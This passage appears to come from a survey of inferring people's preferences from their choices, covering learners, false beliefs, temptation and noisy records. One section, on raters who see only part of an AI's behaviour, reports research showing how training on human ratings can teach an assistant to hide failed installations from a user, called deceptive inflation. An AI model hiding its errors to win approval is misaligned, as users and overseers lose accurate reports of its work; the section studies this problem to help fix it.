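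Chan and colleagues saw this behaviour emerge in a variant where the robot moves first. In each round, it decides whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained robot began by pulling all the arms about equally often, which gave the person experience of each. It then let the person choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm the person seemed to like best. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

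### The cost of assuming that people know their tastes

If Harriet knew her taste and made only random slips, Robbie could bring the flavour she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from this rule stays finite however long the game lasts. If she is still learning her taste, the rule can fail permanently. Suppose Harriet knows what vanilla is worth and always asks for the flavour that has been better so far. If her first helping of durian happens to be worse than vanilla, she asks for vanilla. Once vanilla is also her most frequent request, Robbie brings only vanilla, and neither of them ever finds out that durian is better on average. Robbie can avoid this by bringing each flavour now and then, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise following her most frequent request. This works as long as she asks most often for whatever has tasted best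 on average.

The table shows how much the assumption worsened the results in the simulations. Each inference score is the logarithm of the probability density that the observer gave to the true payout rates after seeing five choices. The prior scores 0, so a negative score means that watching the choices made the observer's inference worse. The last two columns show how much the robot's help changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds.

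| How the person learns | Inference score, correct model | Inference score, person assumed informed | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, person assumed informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best arm so far, with occasional random picks (epsilon-greedy) | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
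| Favours arms that might be good, with noise (upper credible limit) | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans ahead almost optimally (Gittins index) | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, the observer that assumed the person already knew what they liked ended up further from the truth than the prior. Help based on that assumption left four of the five worse off than no help. The near-optimal planner did slightly worse with help than without it even when the robot used the correct model, because the robot's training was only approximate and there was little to improve.

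Giles and Chan found a similar effect in their slippery grid. With 25 candidates, the true reward function starts with a probability of 4 percent. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, the true function's probability was barely higher after 181 trajectories. Mistaking an expert for a learner did about as much harm. The first trajectories misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting participants rehearse before an experimenter records anything. But for some kinds of learner, rehearsal discards the attempts that would be most informative to an observer with the right model.

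Nobody knows exactly how a given person learns, so it matters how accurate a model of their learning has to be. Giles and Chan's results are encouraging. They varied a number between 0 and 1 that controls how the simulated person assigns credit for a reward to earlier actions. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent. The bandit results are more mixed. A robot trained to help epsilon-greedy learners also helped the other three imperfect ones, but epsilon-greedy learners lost reward whenever the robot assumed a different strategy.

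Even knowing a person's exact biases may not help the robot much. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a learner who gives losses more weight than gains and misjudges probabilities. They told the robot the precise form of these biases and let it see what kind of result each pull produced, but not its value to the person. In a game where the riskier arm was better, the robot raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, an improvement that was not statistically significant. An unbiased player earned 100.4.

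All of these people were simulated. The results show that mistaking a learner for an expert can be harmful, but not how harmful it would be with real people, who may learn in ways unlike any of the five in the table.

### What long observation can recover

If Harriet eventually learns her taste, her early experiments make up less and less of the record, so Robbie may only need to wait. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when waiting is enough. They consider two kinds of learner and ask what an observer who sees only actions can infer about the rewards.

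The first is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can predict this learner's favourite action well by betting that the latest action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the learner's total loss after T rounds is at most f(T), the observer's is at most f(T) + 1. When the state changes from round to round, the observer can apply the same rule separately to each state, and the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of states.

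But the observer cannot learn how good the other actions are. Suppose Harriet orders durian on every visit. She has no regret whether durian is the only flavour she likes or she likes all flavours equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the observer's estimate of her rewards stays wrong by a fixed amount, no matter how many times she visits.

The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann model, using reward estimates that approach the true values over time. They keep choosing every option now and then, so the choice frequencies give information about all the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer treat the person as if they had always known the rewards, and calculate the rewards that would explain the frequencies. If Harriet is choosing between two flavours and β is known, the estimated utility of durian minus that of vanilla is ln(share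 of durian / share of vanilla) divided by β.

Suppose Harriet likes durian, so the true difference is 10, and β is 0.2. For her first ten visits she chooses at random, and from then on she knows her taste and buys durian 88 percent of the time. If her purchases match these probabilities, the observer's estimate changes as follows:

| Visits | Share of durian | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
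| 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 69% | 4.0 |
| 100 | 84% | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 9.8 |

The estimate approaches the truth, but ten visits' worth of experiments still distort it noticeably after a hundred visits. Similarly, by the general theorem, if the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's stays within roughly the same limit, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some option, because the observer has few choices to judge it by.

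| What the observer wants to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action, up to a constant | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

Anyone who knows the reward of every action also knows which is best, and in the case without changing states, small errors in the rewards imply a small loss from acting on them. The bounds conjectured in the last column would be stronger, because they do not get worse when the person rarely chooses some option.

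Both kinds of learner are assumed to succeed. If Harriet likes durian but gives it up after one bad spoonful, she is neither kind, because she loses 10 units on every later visit and her estimate never improves, however long we wait. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance, as the taste of a spoonful does.

### Estimating learning from purchases

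Economists and marketing researchers have fitted models of this kind to real shoppers since the 1980s. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, made it practical to estimate much richer ones. In their model of detergent buyers, each household starts with a normal prior over the quality of each brand, with variance σ₁². Every use of the brand gives a reading of its quality plus normal noise with variance σ₂², perhaps because some stains are harder than others. After n uses, the variance of the household's belief is

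1 / (1/σ₁² + n/σ₂²)

Advertisements provide further, noisier readings. The researcher sees purchases and knows which advertisements a household could have watched, but not what it concluded from either. This is Robbie's problem with the unseen spoonful, repeated every week for several brands at once. Erdem and Keane dealt with it by simulation:

1. Pick trial values for the brands' qualities, the noise and the households' attitudes.
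2. For each household, draw at random a series of experiences that it might have had with the brands it bought.
3. Work out what the household would have believed before each purchase, and how probable the purchase was given that belief.
4. Multiply these probabilities together, and average the result over many random series.
5. Adjust the trial values until the recorded purchases are as probable as possible.

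*Learning Models*, a survey of this research by Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), reports that the estimates come from 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, who chose among seven brands over 51 weeks. Houlding's account of the study gives 3,000 households. The study used records from two earlier years to estimate what each household already knew when the 51 weeks began. An observer who skips this step will treat experienced people as beginners, or beginners as experienced.

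Ching and colleagues compare three models using a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and on which lower is better. A standard formula for brand loyalty, based on a weighted average of past purchases, scored 7,531. A learning model in which households consider only the next purchase scored 7,384, and one in which they also value what they will learn scored 7,378. Adding learning therefore improved the fit by about 150 points, and adding foresight improved it by only 6. Erdem and Keane tried to estimate how much households care about the following week compared with the present one, and got 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02. Over a year, a value one standard error lower implies that households care roughly a third as much about the future as the present, and a value one standard error higher implies that they care nearly three times as much. Because the estimate was so imprecise,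 Erdem and Keane fixed the number at 0.995.

Shoppers may still consider the future despite this result. Households had fairly precise beliefs about detergents before trying them, so they had little to gain from experimenting, and a far-sighted household would have bought much the same things as a short-sighted one. The estimates also show that households dislike uncertainty about quality, which discourages them from trying unfamiliar brands and makes any curiosity harder to see in their purchases. An observer who attributed their loyalty entirely to a preference for the familiar brand would overestimate how much better they think it is.

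Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, analysed 98,634 prescriptions for ulcer drugs given to 34,972 patients in Rome. They treated doctor and patient as a single decision-maker who does not know at first how well each drug will relieve that patient's symptoms or cure the illness. Each prescription gives the decision-maker a noisy signal of both effects. The researchers cannot observe these signals, so they average over them by simulation, as Erdem and Keane did.

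Crawford and Shum estimate that one prescription resolves over two-thirds of a patient's initial uncertainty. For ranitidine, the market leader, the variance in symptom relief across patients is about 2.48 and the noise variance of a single reading is about 1.00, so the first prescription removes 2.48 / (2.48 + 1.00) = 71 percent of the variance. Their simulations suggest that patients who can experiment end up almost as well off as if they had known from the start which drug suited them.

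What an observer can learn from a choice depends partly on when it was made. Crawford and Shum use first prescriptions mainly to estimate what doctors believed beforehand, and choices late in long treatments to estimate how well the drugs suited the patients. A group of older drugs accounted for 23 percent of first prescriptions but 10 percent of fourth ones, while ranitidine's share rose from 57 to 68 percent. An observer who took first prescriptions as preferences would greatly overrate the older drugs, though their share fell partly because patients with mild illnesses recovered and left the data.

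A fixed preference would not easily explain how patients switch between drugs. Among patients who received eight prescriptions, 10 percent changed drug at the second, 9 percent at the third and 3 percent at the fourth. The rate then rose again to between 6 and 10 percent. Crawford and Shum suggest that early switches are experiments, and that later ones happen when patients have learned that a drug does not suit them. They call this evidence only suggestive, and they built their model on the assumption that doctors look ahead.

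### Learning, habit and settled taste

Purchases alone cannot prove that anyone is learning. Ching and colleagues cite a theorem by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain, which implies that a sufficiently flexible mixture of people with fixed tastes can reproduce any pattern in which past choices seem to influence present ones. Suppose 45 percent of an ice-cream shop's customers never buy durian. All of them may have always disliked it. Or every customer of the shop may have started out like Harriet and tried one spoonful, in which case about 22 percent of those who refuse durian would enjoy it. The researcher has to rule out one explanation by assumption or find other evidence.

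Other causes of repetition are also hard to separate from learning. A shopper may stay with a brand out of habit, or stock up when the price falls. Ching and colleagues note that a learning model and a stockpiling model fitted ketchup purchases about equally well and made very similar predictions. Matthew Osborne studied the detergent market with a model that included learning and a cost of switching brands, and found signs of both. When he left learning out, he underestimated how strongly a change in one brand's price affects another's sales by up to 45 percent.

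Sometimes a longer record is enough to show that people are still learning. Several studies had concluded that telephone customers were irrational because many paid a flat rate when paying per call would have saved them money. Eugenio Miravete followed customers in Kentucky for longer and found that they learned how much they used the telephone and changed plans to reduce their bills. Over a short period, their ignorance of their own usage had looked like a lasting mistake or a preference for flat rates.

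Ching and colleagues recommend more direct measurements of what people learn. Tülin Erdem and three colleagues studied computer buyers using both their eventual purchases and the regular ratings they gave each brand while still deciding. If ratings moved sharply after people consulted a source of information, the researchers could infer that people trusted that source. Similarly, Robbie could ask Harriet how the spoonful tasted. If she answers truthfully that it was pleasant, the probability that she likes durian is 0.727. It stays there even if she then buys vanilla by mistake, because whether she likes durian affects her choice only through how the spoonful tasted.

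## What if the person does not see the situation as it is?

Harriet may know exactly what she likes and still be wrong about the world. She can order durian from a tub that has gone off, or walk to a shop that has closed. She can correct this kind of mistake by checking the facts, such as whether the shop is open, but not by tasting more to learn what she likes. Robbie has to allow for such mistakes because a false belief can lead to the same behaviour as a different preference.

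### One walk, several explanations

Suppose Harriet has eaten durian often and knows whether she likes it. A café a short walk to her left sold only durian ice cream until it closed last week, and the kiosk next door to it sells only vanilla. A stall to her right sells durian ice cream, but it is a longer walk away. Robbie knows the café has closed, but doesn't know whether Harriet does. She turns left.

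If she dislikes durian, she would turn left for the vanilla whatever she believed about the café. If she likes durian and thinks the café is open, she would turn left too. She would turn right only if she likes durian and knows that the café has closed. Robbie therefore needs a joint posterior over her preference θ and her belief about the world, b:

P(θ, b | o) ∝ P(θ, b) × P(o | θ, b)

Suppose she takes the direction that suits her with probability 0.9. Robbie starts with even odds on her taste and, separately, even odds on whether she has heard about the café.

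| Taste | Belief about the café | Prior | Probability of turning left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes durian | Open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Likes durian | Closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Dislikes durian | Open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Dislikes durian | Closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Adding up the rows for each taste, Robbie gets a probability of 0.36 that Harriet likes durian. If Robbie had assumed that she knew about the closure, the probability would have been 0.1. The possibility that she has a false belief weakens the evidence, even if she is well informed. Evans also points out this difficulty in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*.

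The walk also links Robbie's estimates of her taste and her belief. Before it, learning what she believed about the café would not have changed Robbie's estimate of her taste. Now the probability that she likes durian falls to 0.1 if Robbie learns that she had heard about the closure, and returns to 0.5 if Robbie learns that she hadn't.

Harriet reaches the café, tries the door, and then buys vanilla at the kiosk. Suppose she would try the door with probability 0.9 if she likes durian and thinks the café is open, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Trying the door then raises the probability that she likes durian to 0.82. Her purchase hardly changes this, because by then vanilla is the only ice cream nearby. Someone who looked only at her purchases would instead count the vanilla as evidence that she prefers it.

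### How people explain each other's behaviour

People make inferences like this about each other all the time. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presents a computer model of how people infer someone's beliefs and desires together. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also infers what the person has seen.

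Participants watched an animated character look for lunch in a scene with two parking places for food trucks. There were three kinds of truck, but not all of them were present. Participants then judged which food the character liked and what it had believed about the trucks. If the character can see a Korean truck but walks on to check the other parking place, it is probably hoping for something better. If it finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one, the best explanation is that it prefers the third kind, Mexican, which is nowhere in the scene. An observer who equated preferences with choices would put Korean food first.

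The model treats the character as a planner who starts with some beliefs about where the trucks are, updates them as more comes into view, and heads for the best meal they expect to find. To explain a path, it weighs each combination of tastes and starting beliefs by how probable that combination makes the path. Its conclusions closely matched the participants' judgements. This is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show that they interpret it correctly, since an animated character has no real tastes to compare their judgements with.

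### Plans that people abandon

People can also misjudge their own future behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) combines false beliefs with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly they favour the present. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

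In the main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal. There are two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Suppose donuts are worth 6, the café is worth 12, and k = 1, so the person divides each value by one plus the number of steps to the meal. The nearer donut branch is three steps away, the further one is four, and the café is six, on a path that passes the further branch. At the start, the café is worth 12/7, or about 1.7, and the nearer donuts 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the further branch, donuts are worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 12/3 = 4, so the person goes in for donuts.

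Evans and colleagues call this person *naive* for not foreseeing the change of mind. A *sophisticated* person with the same tastes knows that they would give in, so they take a longer route that avoids the donuts.

The naive person's path looks odd to an observer who doesn't account for temptation, because someone who wanted donuts should have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café should have kept walking. Once the observer allows for temptation, they can use the path to put limits on the café's value. If the donuts are worth 6, the café must be worth more than 10.5, or the person would not have set out for it, and less than 18, or they would have walked past the donuts.

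Evans and colleagues wrote a program that jointly infers the person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and carelessness. It often finds several good explanations. For example, the sophisticated person's longer route passes the noodle shop. If that shop is closed, the person may have taken the route to avoid donuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. As with Harriet's café, the route is evidence of a liking for noodles only if the person thought the shop was open.

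In another case, the person ate donuts twice and ate at the café once, taking the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that they preferred donuts and had to treat the café visit as an error.

The researchers compared the program's explanations with people's in three experiments:

- They told 120 participants that the person knew the area and showed them earlier visits to the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the two routes.
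- Another 71 participants, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. For each route, they and the program agreed on the three leading explanations. Both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation, which fits only a narrow range of utilities.
- Fifty participants saw the two donut meals and the one café meal. Of these, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café.

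The 54 percent in the last result is hard to distinguish from an even split, because the margin of error is seven percentage points. The result still shows that many people don't simply count meals. Evans and colleagues also want a better standard than human opinion for judging such programs, since people may share the same wrong theory of why others eat donuts.

### Mistaken ideas about how the world works

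Besides being wrong about a single fact, such as whether a shop is open, a person can be wrong about what their actions lead to. Suppose the muddy route through Harriet's market has dried out, but she still expects mud whenever she turns left at the fountain. If Robbie assumes she knows the ground is dry, Robbie will mistake her detours for a dislike of left turns.

Rawat and Rust explain that an observer cannot recover both rewards and beliefs from behaviour without strong assumptions. Cao and colleagues showed that even when the person's beliefs are known, behaviour in a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined. With 10 states and 3 actions, unknown beliefs about where each action leads add another 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 numbers.

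Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that many newer programs implicitly rely on the same assumption. These programs learn rewards directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without accounting for what people expected to happen.

Alternatively, the observer may already know what the person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Axel Anderson, Rust and two colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and that the server's beliefs follow a fairly simple formula. They could then estimate players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. They concluded that players serve less well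 than they could because these beliefs are distorted. If they had assumed accurate beliefs, they would have had to suppose that players care about something besides winning.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) also starts from a known goal and infers how badly a person remembers. The simulated person looks at an object in a room, walks up a corridor, and has to turn towards a matching object at the end. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, the memory from a single look has a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of lasting three steps, so the person looks several times before leaving. At 0.7, they walk up the corridor, forget, and go back to check. At 1, they turn at random without looking at the object first.

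The program allows for forgetting because an observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the person enjoys the room. It considers eleven possible forgetting rates and simulates many possible memories for each. After every step, it calculates what someone with each set of memories would believe and how likely they would be to take the action just observed. It then shifts probability towards the rates under which that action was most likely. The average error in the estimated rate had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100.

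Zhu and colleagues used these estimates to train an assistant. It rarely helped people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful people which way to go. The program was given the maze, the goal and the way memories fade, so it did not have to infer any preferences and had far less to work out than an observer of real people would.

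### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

In the opposite case, the observer knows what the person believes and wants to learn what they value. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that the person's uncertainty makes this easier for yes-or-no decisions.

In their main example, a doctor in an emergency room decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can make two mistakes, treating someone who is not having one or failing to treat someone who is. Let the first mistake cost c and the second 1 − c, with no cost for a correct decision. One number is enough because only the relative cost of the two mistakes affects the decision. If the patient's records and test results imply a probability q of a heart attack, the expected costs are

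treat: c × (1 − q)

do not treat: (1 − c) × q

Treating is at least as good as not treating when q ≥ c, so the doctor's threshold for treating is c. A doctor who treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is 20 percent or more therefore regards a missed heart attack as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad as needless treatment.

To find the threshold, the observer calculates q for each patient and looks for the value at which the doctor's decisions change. If the doctor sends home a patient at 17 percent and treats one at 23 percent, c lies between 0.17 and 0.23. The observer learns nothing about c from a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, because every doctor would treat that patient. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is this clear, no method can find c, however many decisions the observer sees.

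For a precise estimate, the observer needs cases close to the threshold on both sides. Suppose that a share of at least p × ε of all cases falls within ε above the threshold, and at least as many within ε below it. The number p is roughly how densely cases cluster around the threshold. The estimate is then within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions m satisfies

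m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

The probability that m independent cases all miss the band above the threshold is at most (1 − pε)^m, and so at most exp(−mpε). The same bound holds for the band below, so the probability of missing at least one band is at most 2 exp(−mpε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

If cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and finding c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower limit of the same form, so no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

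The result extends to doctors who ignore some of the evidence. If the observer knows that a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula applies, with q replaced by a similar quantity based on those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. This case also requires a technical condition that different ways of ignoring evidence don't resemble each other too closely. If the observer knows only that a doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data is not enough to find c.

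The method can also reveal unequal treatment. If a doctor requires a lower probability of a heart attack to treat insured patients than uninsured ones, the observer will find a different c for each group.

The doctor's uncertainty is useful because the observer knows q for every patient and assumes that the doctor judges it correctly from the evidence they use, whereas Robbie, in the café example, did not know what Harriet believed. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.2 thinks heart attacks are twice as likely as they are. This doctor will start treating at a true probability of 10 percent, so the observer will infer that c = 0.1. The doctor will seem to regard a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as needless treatment, when the true figure is four. Seeing more decisions will make the observer more confident in the wrong value. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the doctor minimises expected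 cost and never makes random mistakes, so real decisions would need a noisier model.

### Raters who see only part of what a machine did

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can only judge what they believe it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People judged the hand from videos and sometimes approved when it was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp.

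Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when developers ignore this problem. In their model, the rater sees a view o of the system's behaviour and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might lie behind it. If G(s) is the total reward of s, the rater judges the view by its expected value:

value of view o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

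The rater's comparisons then follow the Boltzmann model, with these expected values as the utilities. Standard training assumes that the rater saw s itself, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each course of events looks to the rater. The system then learns to make events look good to the rater.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −10 if the assistant hides it, while skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant skipped the installation and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure. The user therefore rates an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1, which is higher than the −5 for a visible error. Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors,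 although the user would much rather see them.

Lang and colleagues prove that this is part of a general pattern. Suppose each course of events always produces the same view, standard training favours a policy that is not the best, and the best policy does not get the top apparent score. Compared with the best policy, the favoured one must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate it more, and its apparent score is higher. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate it less, but its true score is lower. For example, an assistant might fill the log with unwanted details because the user would otherwise suspect it of skipping work.

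If the developers know what the user believes on seeing each view, they can try to work backwards from the ratings to the true values. The empty log gives them one equation:

0.9 × G(skipped) + 0.1 × G(hidden failure) = −1

If another kind of log shows when an installation was skipped, the developers can learn from its ratings that G(skipped) = 0, and the equation then gives G(hidden failure) = −10. Without that log, they have one equation and two unknowns. Values of −1 for both would fit equally well, and a system trained on those values would still score higher for hiding an error than for showing it.

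In general, a correct model of the raters' beliefs lets the developers recover the true values, up to a constant, exactly when every possible difference between two reward functions' values would change the expected value of at least one view. In symbols, if D(s) is such a difference and Σ B(s | o) × D(s) = 0 for every view o, then D must be zero everywhere. If the condition fails, several sets of values fit the ratings, and some of them can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

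Lang and colleagues tested this on two small installation tasks with a simulated rater, using two settings for each. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases. Training with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, though one of these was luck, because the ratings there were not enough to determine the values. When the condition holds, small errors in the developers' model of the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

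In practice, nobody could list a rater's probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré assume that raters think in terms of a few features, such as whether the hand is near the ball and whether it is holding it. Each feature has a value to the rater, and the rating is the sum of the values of the features the rater believes are present. Suppose a rater gives 2 to a clip where the hand seems to be near the ball and 10 to a clip where the hand seems to be both near the ball and holding it, which makes holding the ball worth 8. If the developers know that the rater mistook the second clip for a grasp, they can correct its value to 2 and reward real grasps.

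They could not do this if every clip seemed to show both features, because the ratings would then reveal only the total of 10. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of everything the system could do if each true combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that raters believed they saw. The raters can be wrong about individual clips, as long as their beliefs vary enough between clips.

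The developers don't need the rater's exact list of features either. A longer list works if a linear formula converts it into the rater's features in a way that agrees with the rater's beliefs about each view, and if the ratings still determine the values under the longer list. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested whether those representations contain the features raters use.

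## What if the observer's record of the behaviour is noisy?

Even if Harriet knows what she likes, has her facts right and buys the flavour she wants, Robbie can still record the wrong one. A camera can misidentify the flavour, a passer-by can block the view, and logs can contain errors. These errors don't change what Harriet eats, but they affect what Robbie can conclude about her preferences.

### A camera that misreads one purchase in ten

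Suppose Harriet has eaten durian often and chooses with β = 0.2. The camera records the wrong flavour in 10 percent of purchases, whichever flavour she buys. To allow for this, Robbie sums over the purchases she might have made, weighting each by the chance that it would produce the record. If the camera records durian, then

P(durian recorded | likes) = 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805

P(durian recorded | dislikes) = 0.9 × 0.168 + 0.1 × 0.832 = 0.234

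Starting from even odds, the probability that she likes durian rises to 0.805 / (0.805 + 0.234) = 0.77. With a perfect camera it would have risen to 0.84. The difference is larger when Harriet chooses more reliably:

| β | Likelihood ratio, perfect camera | Likelihood ratio, 10% misread | Probability that she likes durian, perfect camera | Probability that she likes durian, 10% misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
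| 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2,980 | 8.98 | 0.9997 | 0.90 |

One record from this camera cannot shift Robbie's odds about Harriet's taste by more than a factor of 9, however reliably she buys what she prefers. The record depends on her taste only through her purchase, and the camera is only nine times as likely to record "durian" when she buys durian as when she buys vanilla. If Robbie's odds were 100 to 1 that she dislikes durian, a record of a durian purchase still leaves them at 11 to 1 or more.

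A second camera with independent errors would help a little. If both cameras record durian, the probability rises to 0.83, and with more cameras it would approach 0.84, the value for a purchase seen clearly. To get above 0.84, Robbie needs to see more purchases. If one camera records two separate purchases as durian, the probability is 0.92.

Treating Harriet as slightly less reliable is not an adequate substitute for modelling the camera's errors. Lowering β to about 0.146 would also give 0.77 for a durian record, but it would make Robbie overconfident when the stakes are higher. Suppose he wants to know whether some other flavour would be 40 units better for her than vanilla or 40 units worse, and the camera records that she bought it. With the lowered β, the odds shift by about 350 to 1 in favour of "better", whereas the correct figure is just under 9 to 1. This happens because mistakes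 become rarer in the Boltzmann model as the stakes rise, while the camera's error rate stays the same.

If Robbie knows the camera's error rate, correcting the frequencies in a long record is easy. A Harriet who likes durian buys it on 88.1 percent of visits, but the camera records a purchase on 80.5 percent. Subtracting the error rate of 0.1 from 0.805 and dividing by 0.8 recovers 0.881. Econometricians use a similar correction for survey answers. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) traces it to a modified likelihood that Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton proposed in 1998. Robbie could measure the error rate by comparing some of the camera's records with till receipts.

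### Errors along a path

For a single purchase, a camera error looks the same as a slip by Harriet. Over a series of actions they look different, because only a slip changes where she goes next. If the camera shows her on the dry route, then in the mud on the far side of the market, then on the dry route again a second later, the middle frame is probably wrong.

To use this kind of clue, the observer sums over whole paths:

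P(records | θ) = Σ P(path | θ) × P(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × P(o₂ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here o₁ is the record of the first step, and the formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The probabilities of one state leading to another cancel when the observer sees the path clearly, but now they matter because they make some paths more plausible than others.

The same sum works when the observer's view is blocked. A hidden step has no record, so its factor drops out, but the path must still connect the steps seen before the gap with those seen after it. Suppose a stall hides both of Harriet's routes from the fountain, and Robbie sees her arrive six steps after she left. Only the dry route takes six steps, so the probability that she minds mud rises to 0.88, the same as if Robbie had watched her all the way. An observer who discarded the hidden steps would have learned nothing. This assumes that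 the blockage is unrelated to her behaviour. If she hides behind the stall whenever she eats durian, a gap in the record is evidence that she is eating it.

In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues applied this idea to 92 videos of pedestrians walking up to cars, away from them or past them. Their program, which extends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, learns how much people like or avoid surfaces and objects such as grass, pavement and parked cars. It uses these preferences to correct the output of a tracker, a program that locates a pedestrian in each frame. It also learns how much to rely on the tracker, and relies less on an imprecise one.

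Knowing what pedestrians prefer made the inferred paths much more accurate. With the start and destination given, the average distance between the inferred path and the true one fell from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels for one tracker and from 19.9 to 5.3 for another. The first tracker reported only confident sightings and left many gaps, which the program could fill. The second reported a position in every frame but tended to drift away from the pedestrian. Drift also violates the assumption that errors are independent, since a tracker that is too far left in one frame will probably be too far left in the next.

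Fixing both ends of the path made the task easier. In a harder test, the program also had to infer the destination. For most activities, its error was close to its minimum once it had seen about 30 percent of the tracker's output.

### Weighing many possible paths

The number of possible paths grows very quickly with their length, so one shortcut is to pick the most likely path and treat it as what happened. For a single purchase, this would mean treating the camera's record as correct and concluding 0.84 instead of 0.77. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, compare this shortcut with a method that considers many paths.

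In their main task, one robot patrols a hallway and another has to reach a goal without being seen. The intruder hides in a room and mostly has to rely on the sound of the patroller's movement. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so one reading suggests how far away the patroller is, and a rise or fall in loudness suggests which way it is moving. The intruder infers how the patroller's reward function values moving forward and turning round, using a procedure called *expectation maximisation*:

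1. Start with random rewards and work out how a patroller with those rewards would behave.
2. Calculate how probable each path is, given that behaviour and the sounds.
3. Average over these paths to estimate how often the patroller moved forward and turned round.
4. Find the rewards that would lead to those averages, and return to step 2 until the averages settle.

There are too many paths to list, so the program samples them in steps 2 and 3. The shortcut instead picks the most likely position and action at each moment separately, without checking whether the patroller could have moved from one position to the next.

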